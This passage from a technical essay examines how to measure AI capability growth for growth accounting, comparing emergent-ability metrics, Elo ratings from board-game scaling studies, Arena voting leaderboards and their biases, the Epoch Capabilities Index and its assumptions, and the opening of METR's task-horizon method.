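Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often want a fully correct answer. If someone asks for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is no more useful than one that is further off, and any partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei also pointed out that some tasks, such as transcribing words into a phonetic alphabet, showed a sharp bend even when researchers measured them by loss. A smooth metric would be valuable if it could predict the jump in the metric people care about, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

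Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden gains in benchmark accuracy to an athlete learning to clear a hurdle. The athlete's jump height improves gradually, while the chance of clearing one metre rises suddenly. But for many real tasks nobody knows the component steps in advance, so a researcher may be able to predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve.

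Both arguments can hold in growth accounting, depending on what the index is for. A jump in accuracy is not evidence of a jump in the underlying skill, so the accounts should not record it as a sudden improvement in methods. But if the index is meant to measure useful work, the metric without partial credit may be closer to what the accountant wants, and the jump belongs in the output.

Later experiments suggest that some jumps do not depend on the metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text. On MMLU, a four-option test of school and professional knowledge, accuracy stayed near 25% until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability that models gave to the right answer showed the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve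 earlier, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation still partly holds, although Du and colleagues argue that this improvement need not mean the models were getting better at the task. Growth accounts based on accuracy would show no effect from extra compute while loss stays above about 2.2.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A true break remains after rescaling, so these results are better evidence for real jumps than a change in accuracy is, though they come from small models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the debate as shifting from whether a metric is continuous to what a score indicates about mastery of the task.

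### Predicting the jump from other benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, came close to meeting Wei's challenge to predict a jump from small models. Wei had suggested using loss to make the prediction, but they used scores on other benchmarks. They collected the scores of 77 public models on common benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages that account for most of the differences between models. Three such averages explained about 97% of the variation, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. Within a family of models trained with one recipe, the first average rose linearly with log compute.

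They then used a logistic curve to predict scores on a new benchmark from these averages. The logistic step applies only to the predicted benchmark, and the capability measures come from raw scores. They fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, using four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The curves predicted where performance would rise, even though the weaker models often scored only slightly better than chance. They were also much more accurate than curves based on training compute. The published predictions also held for models released later.

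With more models, the supposed jumps looked like steep but smooth sigmoids. This fits the first half of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument without a change of metric, because a few widely spaced models can make any steep curve look like a jump.

Ruan and colleagues also convert their capability measure into the compute that Meta's Llama 2 models would need to match a given score. This compute-equivalent unit works for models whose own compute is secret, such as GPT-4. The conversion relies on a straight line fitted to a family with only three sizes, and the line differs by benchmark, so one model can have several Llama 2 equivalents.

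Another weakness of their measure as an output index is that a weighted average of raw accuracies has a floor and a ceiling. The measure was linear in log compute for the models of 2023 and 2024, which still scored in the middle of the range on most of the underlying tests, but it will flatten as models approach full marks.

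## Head-to-head contests: Elo ratings

A benchmark stops measuring progress once models correctly answer all its valid questions. Head-to-head contests don't have this limit, because each result depends on the opponent rather than on a fixed list of questions. Chess organisations convert these results into Elo ratings, and researchers now rate AI systems the same way.

### From rating gaps to odds

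If player A has rating r_A and player B has rating r_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. In games without draws, E is the chance that A wins. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
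| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Because the zero point is arbitrary, percentage growth in Elo is meaningless, as it is for the Epoch Capabilities Index. A program that gains 100 points is expected to score 64% against its earlier version, wherever the zero is set.

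The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the same predictions from a strength γ for each player:

E = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), with r = 400 × log₁₀ γ

A player with zero strength never wins, and a player who doubles in strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. Strength is therefore on a ratio scale, so its percentage growth is meaningful. A gain of 100 Elo points, for example, is a 78% increase in strength. Combined indexes use the same logistic curve, with a benchmark question in place of the opponent.

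### Compute and strength in board games

The best controlled evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and Jones varied compute through neural network size and training length. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the models and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games for each pair. Because another program, MoHex, plays these boards perfectly, he could set perfect play at zero Elo.

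On each board, the best rating at a given amount of compute was flat at first, then rose linearly with log compute, and flattened again at perfect play. The slope was about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute on every board size.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago. They trained networks of many sizes, repeated each run six times, and calculated ratings for 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. Ratings again rose linearly with log compute until they neared perfect play. A straight line in Elo is a power law in strength:

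γ = A × C^α

Here C is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. The exponent α rises by 1 for each additional 400 Elo points that a tenfold increase in compute yields.

| Game | Exponent α | Elo gained from tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | About 1.25 | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
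| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

Jones rounds the Hex result to a player with twice the compute winning two thirds of the time, which would be an exponent of 1. He notes that the odds are the same in a game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. The Oware exponent is the least reliable, because the largest networks failed to learn the game properly and played worse than smaller ones.

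The formula has the same form as Solow's production function with a single input, and the weight on compute comes from the controlled runs. Suppose a new Hex program uses ten times the compute of last year's and rates 700 points higher. Compute explains 500 points and better methods explain 200, so the compute-equivalent residual is 10 to the power 200/500, or 2.5-fold. The new program is 56 times as strong, with a factor of 17.8 from compute and 3.2 from methods. The slope is constant between the two flat stretches, so a researcher can measure it on small models and apply it to larger ones. There is also little doubt that the index measures the right thing, since playing Hex well and winning at Hex are nearly the same.

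Pretraining loss is not linked as directly to the result that matters. Neumann and Gros also measured how closely their Connect Four networks matched a perfect solver in judging positions and choosing moves. As the networks grew, their error in judging positions fell and then rose, while their Elo ratings kept rising.

Ratings also depend on the compute used during play. AlphaZero searches through possible moves before choosing one, and Jones found that a program with ten times more training compute could reach the same rating with about 15 times less search. Growth accounting for training compute therefore has to hold search constant, as both studies did.

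### Where games fail too

Three games in these studies showed a clear trend up to perfect play, and all three had a ceiling there. Beyond that ceiling, compute's share of progress is undefined, as it is on a benchmark that has reached its ceiling.

In games that can end in a draw, ratings bunch together before they reach the ceiling. Suppose the better of two chess engines wins 8% of their games, loses 2% and draws 90%. If a draw counts as half a win, it scores 53%, which implies a gap of 21 Elo points. If only decisive games count, its odds of winning are four to one, which implies a gap of 241 points. The basic Bradley-Terry model assumes that every game has a winner, as *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) explains, so the researcher must add a rule for draws, and the choice of rule can change the measured pace of progress more than tenfold. Engine tournament organisers often start games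 from unbalanced positions to get more decisive results, which widens the rating gaps without making any engine better.

Games also differ in how reliably the stronger side wins. A player who wins 60% of single games is 70 points ahead. If the same two players play nine-game matches, the better one wins 73% of them, a gap of 176 points, though neither player's skill has changed. Differences in reliability could be one reason why added compute raises Elo more in Hex than in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros call the cause unclear and suggest the type of game or the design of the networks as possible explanations. As with other rescalings, the compute-equivalent residual hardly changes as long as the slope and the yearly gain come from the same kind of contest.

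A single rating also assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A's odds of beating B are two to one and B's odds of beating C are three to one, A's odds of beating C should be six to one. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule completely, and real games break it partly. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo can put two players in the wrong order even in a game without rock-paper-scissors cycles.

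For example, one chess program in *CHSM8* (2026) was rated 1890 and two rivals 2001 and 2021, based only on games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine set to play at a reduced level. These ratings predict that the program would score about 35% and 32% against the rivals, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. Neumann and Gros checked for this problem by recalculating their Connect Four ratings using only games that involved players built from a perfect solver. The exponent on network size was almost the same, so the choice of opponents mattered little in their case.

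### Language models rated by votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, turns ordinary requests to language models into contests. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a user asks any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to rate each language model. The rating measures the odds of winning a vote, so its meaning depends on the opposing models, the questions people ask and the answers they like.

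The pool of opponents affects even the simplest comparison over time. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports ratings from its own voting site on a scale that sets the average model at 1,000. Adding stronger models to such a scale lowers every older model's rating, so researchers have to track each model's gap to a fixed reference model. But old and new models are rarely compared directly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The gap between the best models of two distant years then has to be estimated through a chain of intermediate opponents.

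In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million votes to test whether such chains hold, and found that they do not for related models. Votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive (in log-odds) as the ratings implied, and votes between two sizes of one generation were 1.26 times as decisive. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ.

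The pairs of different sizes matter most for growth accounting because researchers use models of one family to measure the slope on compute. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, a gap of 105 points. Their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, or 73 points. A slope from the direct votes would be 45% steeper, and applying it to a yearly trend between unrelated models would overstate compute's contribution. Counting ties as half a win for each side, as LMArena does, reduces the multiplier for different sizes from 1.26 to 1.10. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard.

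### Whose votes, and for what

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that a single ranking hides groups of voters who disagree. They analysed about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models and found that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair. (Their abstract says nearly two thirds.) This is weaker evidence of such groups than it looks, because votes can cancel at that rate even if all voters share the same tastes. If one model wins 64 of 100 votes against another, its rival's 36 votes cancel 36 of those wins, so 72 votes cancel in total.

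Their comparison of languages is better evidence. Ratings fitted to voters of one language or language family were much further apart than ratings fitted to random groups of votes. Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic. Some groups may be too small to rank 52 models well, since the cut-off was only 50 votes. But if languages differ this much, a change in the mix of voters could move the trend without any change in the models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two quite different sets of voter preferences that produce identical pairwise results, so the Bradley-Terry model could miss such divisions altogether.

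According to Moondra and colleagues, only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth in May 2026. By the Elo formula, the top model would win 57% of votes between them (they give 53%). The models may really be that similar, but two capable models can also both answer an easy question well, and the vote then depends on taste or ends in a tie. In either case, growth accounts based on these ratings would find little progress among the leaders. When gaps are this small, a few votes can also decide first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two human votes swapped the top two models, though this hardly affects a growth rate because their ratings must have been almost equal.

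Voters' taste in presentation also affects ratings. Since May 2025, Arena's default rating has adjusted for an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, so combining ratings from before and after that date would mix two measures. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied about 137,000 decisive French-language votes from another site and found that bold type and varied vocabulary had the most stable association with winning. It also points out that the earlier work behind Arena's adjustment could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of a better answer. The adjustment removes real output if clear formatting helps readers, but if it doesn't, unadjusted ratings count formatting changes as progress in methods.

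Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in expert judgement, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9 × 13 inch rectangular one.

### Private testing and LMArena's reply

Developers can also test several versions of a model on the site and publish the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in 2025. They argue that picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the published rating. Their paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069.

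LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes come in. It also notes that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlap and that any developer may submit several versions. It promised to mark some ratings as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

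The reply is convincing about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is roughly 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would on average be rated about 14 points too high. This is close to LMArena's figure and small compared with a typical yearly gain.

Luck is only part of the problem, because the versions usually differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, says that helping developers select the best model is part of a benchmark's job. More votes will not remove the gain from this selection, since the chosen version really does please voters more. Simon Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised for human preference. The site then added the publicly available version separately. A growth account that paired the customised version's rating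 with the public version's training compute would have matched one version's output to another's input.

Training on the site's own data has a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain is equivalent to about 200 Elo points, and the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is not firm evidence about human votes. If even part of the gain carried over to human votes, the accounts would count it as better methods at unchanged compute, although the model had mainly learned what one website's visitors ask and prefer.

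## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A combined index joins the limited ranges of many benchmarks into one scale, much as Elo ratings link chess players who have never played each other. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method Ho and colleagues developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

### From scores to capabilities

Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

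score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The discrimination α_b sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the discrimination is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above scores 88%. If the discrimination is 2, a model one unit above scores 88%. The formula doesn't include release dates or compute, so the steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

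The data are 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores. They estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 discriminations by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. After two constants are set, 253 numbers remain to be estimated, with an average of about five scores per number. A small penalty on large values (regularisation) keeps models and benchmarks with few scores from getting extreme estimates.

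An imaginary example with three models and two benchmarks shows how the joining works.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 5% |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 73% |

We set benchmark 1's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1, which gives Old a capability of 1 and Middle a capability of 2. On benchmark 2, Middle's log-odds are two units higher than Old's, so benchmark 2 has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. New's score of 73% on benchmark 2 gives it a capability of 3, one unit above Middle.

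If Old had scored 12% on benchmark 2 instead of 5%, the discrimination would be 1 and New would be at 4, two units ahead of Middle. The gap between two stronger models therefore depends partly on a weak model's score on a test that is far too hard for it. On a test of 100 questions, seven lucky answers by Old would double the gap between New and Middle.

Real data have the same weakness at the top of the range. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on those benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks for that reason. Elsewhere the formula predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25.

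### Two free constants

The zero point and unit of the capability scores are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only their difference. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves every prediction the same.

Ho and colleagues fix both constants with WinoGrande, a 2019 test in which a model works out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. They set its difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1, so a one-unit rise in capability adds one to the log-odds of a right answer on WinoGrande. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the odds on that test by about 1.7. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 3, the same rise would multiply the odds by about 5.

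Epoch AI instead sets the scale of the public index with two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort (150). One of the original units equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 to 16 points a year, which agrees with the trend in Epoch AI's later data.

The choice of anchor can affect the fit a little because of the penalty on large values. Without the penalty, changing the anchor would only relabel the scale. When Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as the anchor, the estimates usually changed very little. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar index with GPQA Diamond as the anchor and notes that an arbitrary origin and unit are not a problem for the price index it then calculates.

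Neither WinoGrande nor a pair of well-known models connects the index to anything outside benchmarks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't have to relate each one to an outside quantity, but the resulting index is harder to interpret.

Epoch AI also refits all models together when new scores arrive, so an old model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. A growth accountant should take every value from one edition of the index, as economists do with revised GDP figures.

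### A residual from the Llama models

The sixfold yearly residual described earlier depends on k, the slope on compute. Ho and colleagues could measure k in only three Llama families of four models each. They used the average slope to calculate b, the quality of the methods, for every model with a known compute figure, and then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models.

Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from k. The next table varies one input at a time, starting from a yearly rise of 0.55 units, a k of 0.168 and 4.5-fold growth in compute.

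| Input | Range | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slope on compute, k | 0.20 to 0.12 | 3.5-fold to 22-fold |
| Yearly rise of the frontier | 0.45 to 0.67 units | 3.2-fold to 12-fold |
| Yearly growth of compute | 5-fold to 4-fold | 5.3-fold to 6.6-fold |

The range for k is only the spread of three estimates, while the range for the frontier's rise is a 95% confidence interval, so comparing the two ranges probably understates the uncertainty in k.

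The estimate also depends on which models are included. Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute used to train them understates what went into them. But developers often don't say which models are distilled. Including all the distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and changes the central estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

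Other ways of estimating the slope change the result much more. A regression of capability on both compute and release date gives about 20-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the pooled slope described earlier, which ignores dates. Regressions on all models at once can't reliably separate compute from methods. The family-based slope avoids this problem but depends on twelve models.

Researchers also have to choose which models count as the frontier. If they follow the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate is ninefold. This approach measures the best methods any developer has used, including developers with small budgets.

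### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Sharing one slope across all models makes sense only if a unit means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend should mean faster progress. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

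Gregory Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lewis argues that the distances between models come from the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. The post compares this to an IQ test, where the designers rank people by their answers and then fit the ranks to a bell curve. Whether the step from 85 to 100 is as large a difference in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145 depends on that convention.

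The example above shows how much the curve can matter. Suppose we replace the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Old and Middle are 15 points apart on benchmark 1 and 22 points apart on benchmark 2, so benchmark 2 is about 1.5 times as steep. New's 46-point lead over Middle on benchmark 2 therefore corresponds to about 31 points on benchmark 1, or about twice the gap between Old and Middle.

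Both curves reproduce all five scores exactly. If the three models came out a year apart, the logistic curve implies steady progress, while the straight line implies that the pace doubled. Their predictions differ only for the missing score, New's on benchmark 1, which should be about 95% under the logistic curve and 100% under the straight line. Even measuring that score could mislead, since a model that knows every answer would also score 95% if one question in twenty were faulty.

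Ho and colleagues compared these two curves on their real data in an appendix.

| Curve | R² | Mean squared error | Akaike information criterion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.864 | 0.0098 | −6,490 |
| Straight line with limits | 0.868 | 0.0095 | −6,472 |

They conclude that the curves perform similarly well. The Akaike criterion, which measures fit after a penalty for the number of parameters, favours the logistic curve, and the other two columns slightly favour the straight line. The comparison covers only fit and omits the capability scores, yearly trend and slope on compute under the straight line, which a growth accountant needs.

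Lewis considers the choice between standard curves a relatively minor problem, because most alternatives would change individual gaps but keep the index's broad, nearly straight rise. For example, Lewis reports that ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. This correlation is only mildly reassuring, because ranks would be a poor output index. A developer who released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one would raise the final model's rank by 100 places.

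A more serious problem is that the index assumes every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark could have its own increasing curve, g_b, so that score = g_b(C), a researcher could replace capability C with any increasing function f(C) and each curve with g_b(f⁻¹(·)) without changing any predicted score. The scores would then determine only the order of the models, not how fast capability grew.

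Assuming that all benchmarks share one curve shape removes the freedom to rescale capability, but only to the extent that the assumption is true. Replacing capability with its exponential turns each symmetrical logistic curve into a lopsided one with a long upper end. To reject the exponential scale, a researcher needs evidence that benchmark curves are not lopsided in this way, which must come mostly from scores near 0% and 100%. Those scores are noisy, and guessing and faulty questions distort them. In a reply to a reader, Lewis asks why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all have the same relationship between score and general capability.

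This matters for growth because benchmark designers write questions that separate current models, so the fit has to divide any rise in scores between better models and more discriminating tests. Lewis ran Epoch AI's code and found that benchmarks released since 2024 had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones, or about twice without regularisation. Over the same period, many new tests measured multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were especially good at. Lewis suggests that this mix of tests could have produced the apparent acceleration of 2024.

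Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The fit is meant to account for a change in discrimination, and it may have done so correctly. Older benchmarks may also look flatter because recent models mostly score near the maximum on them. To guard against the general problem, *The Price of Intelligence* first fixes its scale using well-tested benchmarks and then adds newer ones, so that a few recent scores can't distort the link between older and newer models.

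Ho and colleagues found that, in a version of the index that includes older data, capability rises by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Many users, however, felt that the earlier jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable, or that sparse data distorted the estimates for older models. Lewis's explanation is that gaps on the index need not match people's sense of how impressive a model is. We can't tell from this mismatch which explanation is right, since users' impressions have no fixed unit either.

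In the comments, a reader asked for a more direct test, which was to refit the index under other common link functions and see whether the acceleration persists. The reader also proposed fitting each model only on older benchmarks, or letting a benchmark's discrimination depend on whether it came out before or after the model. Lewis expected the acceleration to persist in the first test and weaken only mildly in the second, and would treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a success.

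These tests would be easy to run, because the published fit takes a few seconds and Epoch AI has made its code public. Anyone running them for growth accounting should also report k for the Llama families under each curve, because the compute-equivalent residual changes if a curve stretches the gaps between the Llama models and the frontier's yearly rise by different factors.

### When every benchmark has the same discrimination

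If all discriminations equal 1, the formula becomes the Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch:

log-odds of a right answer = capability − difficulty

With equal discriminations, a model that is one unit more capable than another has 2.7 times the odds of answering any question correctly, easy or hard. Elo gaps are meaningful because they have this property. If discriminations differ, the same lead multiplies the odds by a different factor on each benchmark.

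Some researchers choose the simpler model for this reason. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) fixes the discriminations at 1 to keep capabilities on a common scale. It uses data from one AI agent at a time, and such data cannot distinguish a steeper test from a more capable agent. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, adapts the ECI but reports it in log-odds multiplied by ten, with one reference agent at 0. To the extent that its tasks have the same discrimination, an agent that scores ten points higher than another has 2.7 times the odds of passing any of them.

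Lewis sees two obstacles to a Rasch version of the ECI. First, someone would have to assemble benchmarks with nearly equal discriminations. Second, the index would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not rise in proportion to capability at real work. For example, an exact comparison of two models on a maths test can still leave open how much better one of them is at mathematics.

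Another problem with the ECI is that it uses average scores instead of results for each question. For example, a benchmark might have half its questions at a difficulty of −2 and half at +2, all following the Rasch model exactly.

| Capability | Right on easier half | Right on harder half | Benchmark score | Log-odds of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
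| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 1.83 |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 |

Capability rises by one unit per row, but the log-odds of the average score rise by 0.45, 0.60, 0.78 and 0.90. The benchmark therefore doesn't follow a logistic curve even though all its questions do, and the shape of its curve depends on how the designers spread the questions' difficulties. Ho and colleagues used averages because results for single questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Collecting those results would let researchers test the logistic assumption on each question, where it is more likely to hold.

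### More than one skill

A single capability score also assumes that models differ along one dimension. Epoch AI supports this assumption with correlations between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high between fields (0.68) as within them (0.79). But Epoch AI also notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. They are therefore better evidence about the long-run trend than about differences between two models released in the same month.

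A single capability score misses some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their fitted score predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation. Google's Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for such patterns. The main component has positive weights on all the leading benchmarks and explains about half of the variation in scores. Another component, of only borderline statistical significance, gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates software and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

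The post describes two worlds in which one component could dominate. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately but improve them all because customers want them. The post treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world. Past scores would look nearly the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, an index fitted to those scores could stop describing progress if developers changed their priorities.

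*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 open models. A model with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best. The one-ability model had only slightly higher average error. Answers to some questions remained correlated after the analysis accounted for these abilities, which violates an assumption of the standard method.

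Their results also give growth accountants a reason to prefer a general factor over raw scores. They measured how consistently performance rises with model size across architectures, benchmarks and contributors, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency reached 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. The test used model size instead of training compute, and many of the 4,000 models are variants of a few originals. The result is still relevant because the main weakness of the Llama estimates was an unstable slope.

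Researchers have also refitted the ECI with four skills per model, which they labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The fit included human test-takers, who find some abstract puzzles easy that models find hard. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale. Part of that improvement probably comes from fitting humans and machines together, so the result is weaker evidence that models alone need four scales.

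The scores filled only 6% of the table, and repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every skill, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last, by more if more time has passed. The second assumption is a problem for growth accounting because, where scores are sparse, it puts some of the expected yearly progress into the output index. Growth measured from the index would then partly reflect the assumption.

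Even when the skills are estimated well, we still have to choose how to combine them. The choice matters if, for example, tenfold compute adds 4 points to a model's knowledge and 1 point to its ability to do long tasks, while a year of better methods adds 1 point to knowledge and 4 points to long tasks.

| Weight on knowledge | Weight on long tasks | Gain from tenfold compute | Gain from a year of better methods | Compute-equivalent residual |
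|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10-fold |
| 20% | 80% | 1.6 | 3.4 | 130-fold |

A change of weights can reverse the ranking of two models, so no choice of link function would remove this disagreement.

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to the general index, so a mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. A growth accountant could calculate a residual for each field if enough models with known compute have scores in it.

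### Which benchmarks get a vote

In the general index, the choice of benchmarks implicitly sets these weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double the weight of its questions in the fit, even though no model's answers had changed. If one benchmark suggests a capability of 2 and another, equally informative, suggests 3, the fit would estimate a capability near 2.5. Splitting the second benchmark would move the estimate to about 2.67.

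In its data, Epoch AI splits FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, into two benchmarks, one for tiers 1–3 and one for tier 4. The split is reasonable because the two parts differ greatly in difficulty, but it also gives advanced mathematics extra weight in the index. Fitting the index to individual questions would remove this arbitrary effect. It would not settle how to weight the benchmarks, because one with 16,000 questions would then outweigh one with a few hundred.

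Developers could also influence the index by concentrating on the tests they publicise. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks from 2024 onwards that leading laboratories had reported with benchmarks the laboratories had not reported. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. It equals about a fifth of a year's progress, though Ho and colleagues put it at a sixth.

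When the index was refitted 100 times, each time without a random set of benchmarks, the frontier rose by a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. With k held at 0.168 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, that range would put the compute-equivalent residual between about 3-fold and 10-fold a year. Dropping benchmarks at random is a mild test of how much the selection matters, since each draw keeps roughly the original mix of skills. A deliberate shift towards coding or long tasks could change the slope on compute as well as the trend.

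## Human working time: task horizons

The task horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, whereas the unit of a combined index is set by convention. Hours have a true zero, so ratios between horizons are meaningful and percentage growth is well defined. However, doubling a model's horizon does not necessarily mean doubling its capability.

### METR's method

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has five steps.

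1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script.
2. Time skilled people on the tasks. More than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts.
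3. Run each AI model about eight times on every task, as an agent that can use software tools, and record each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

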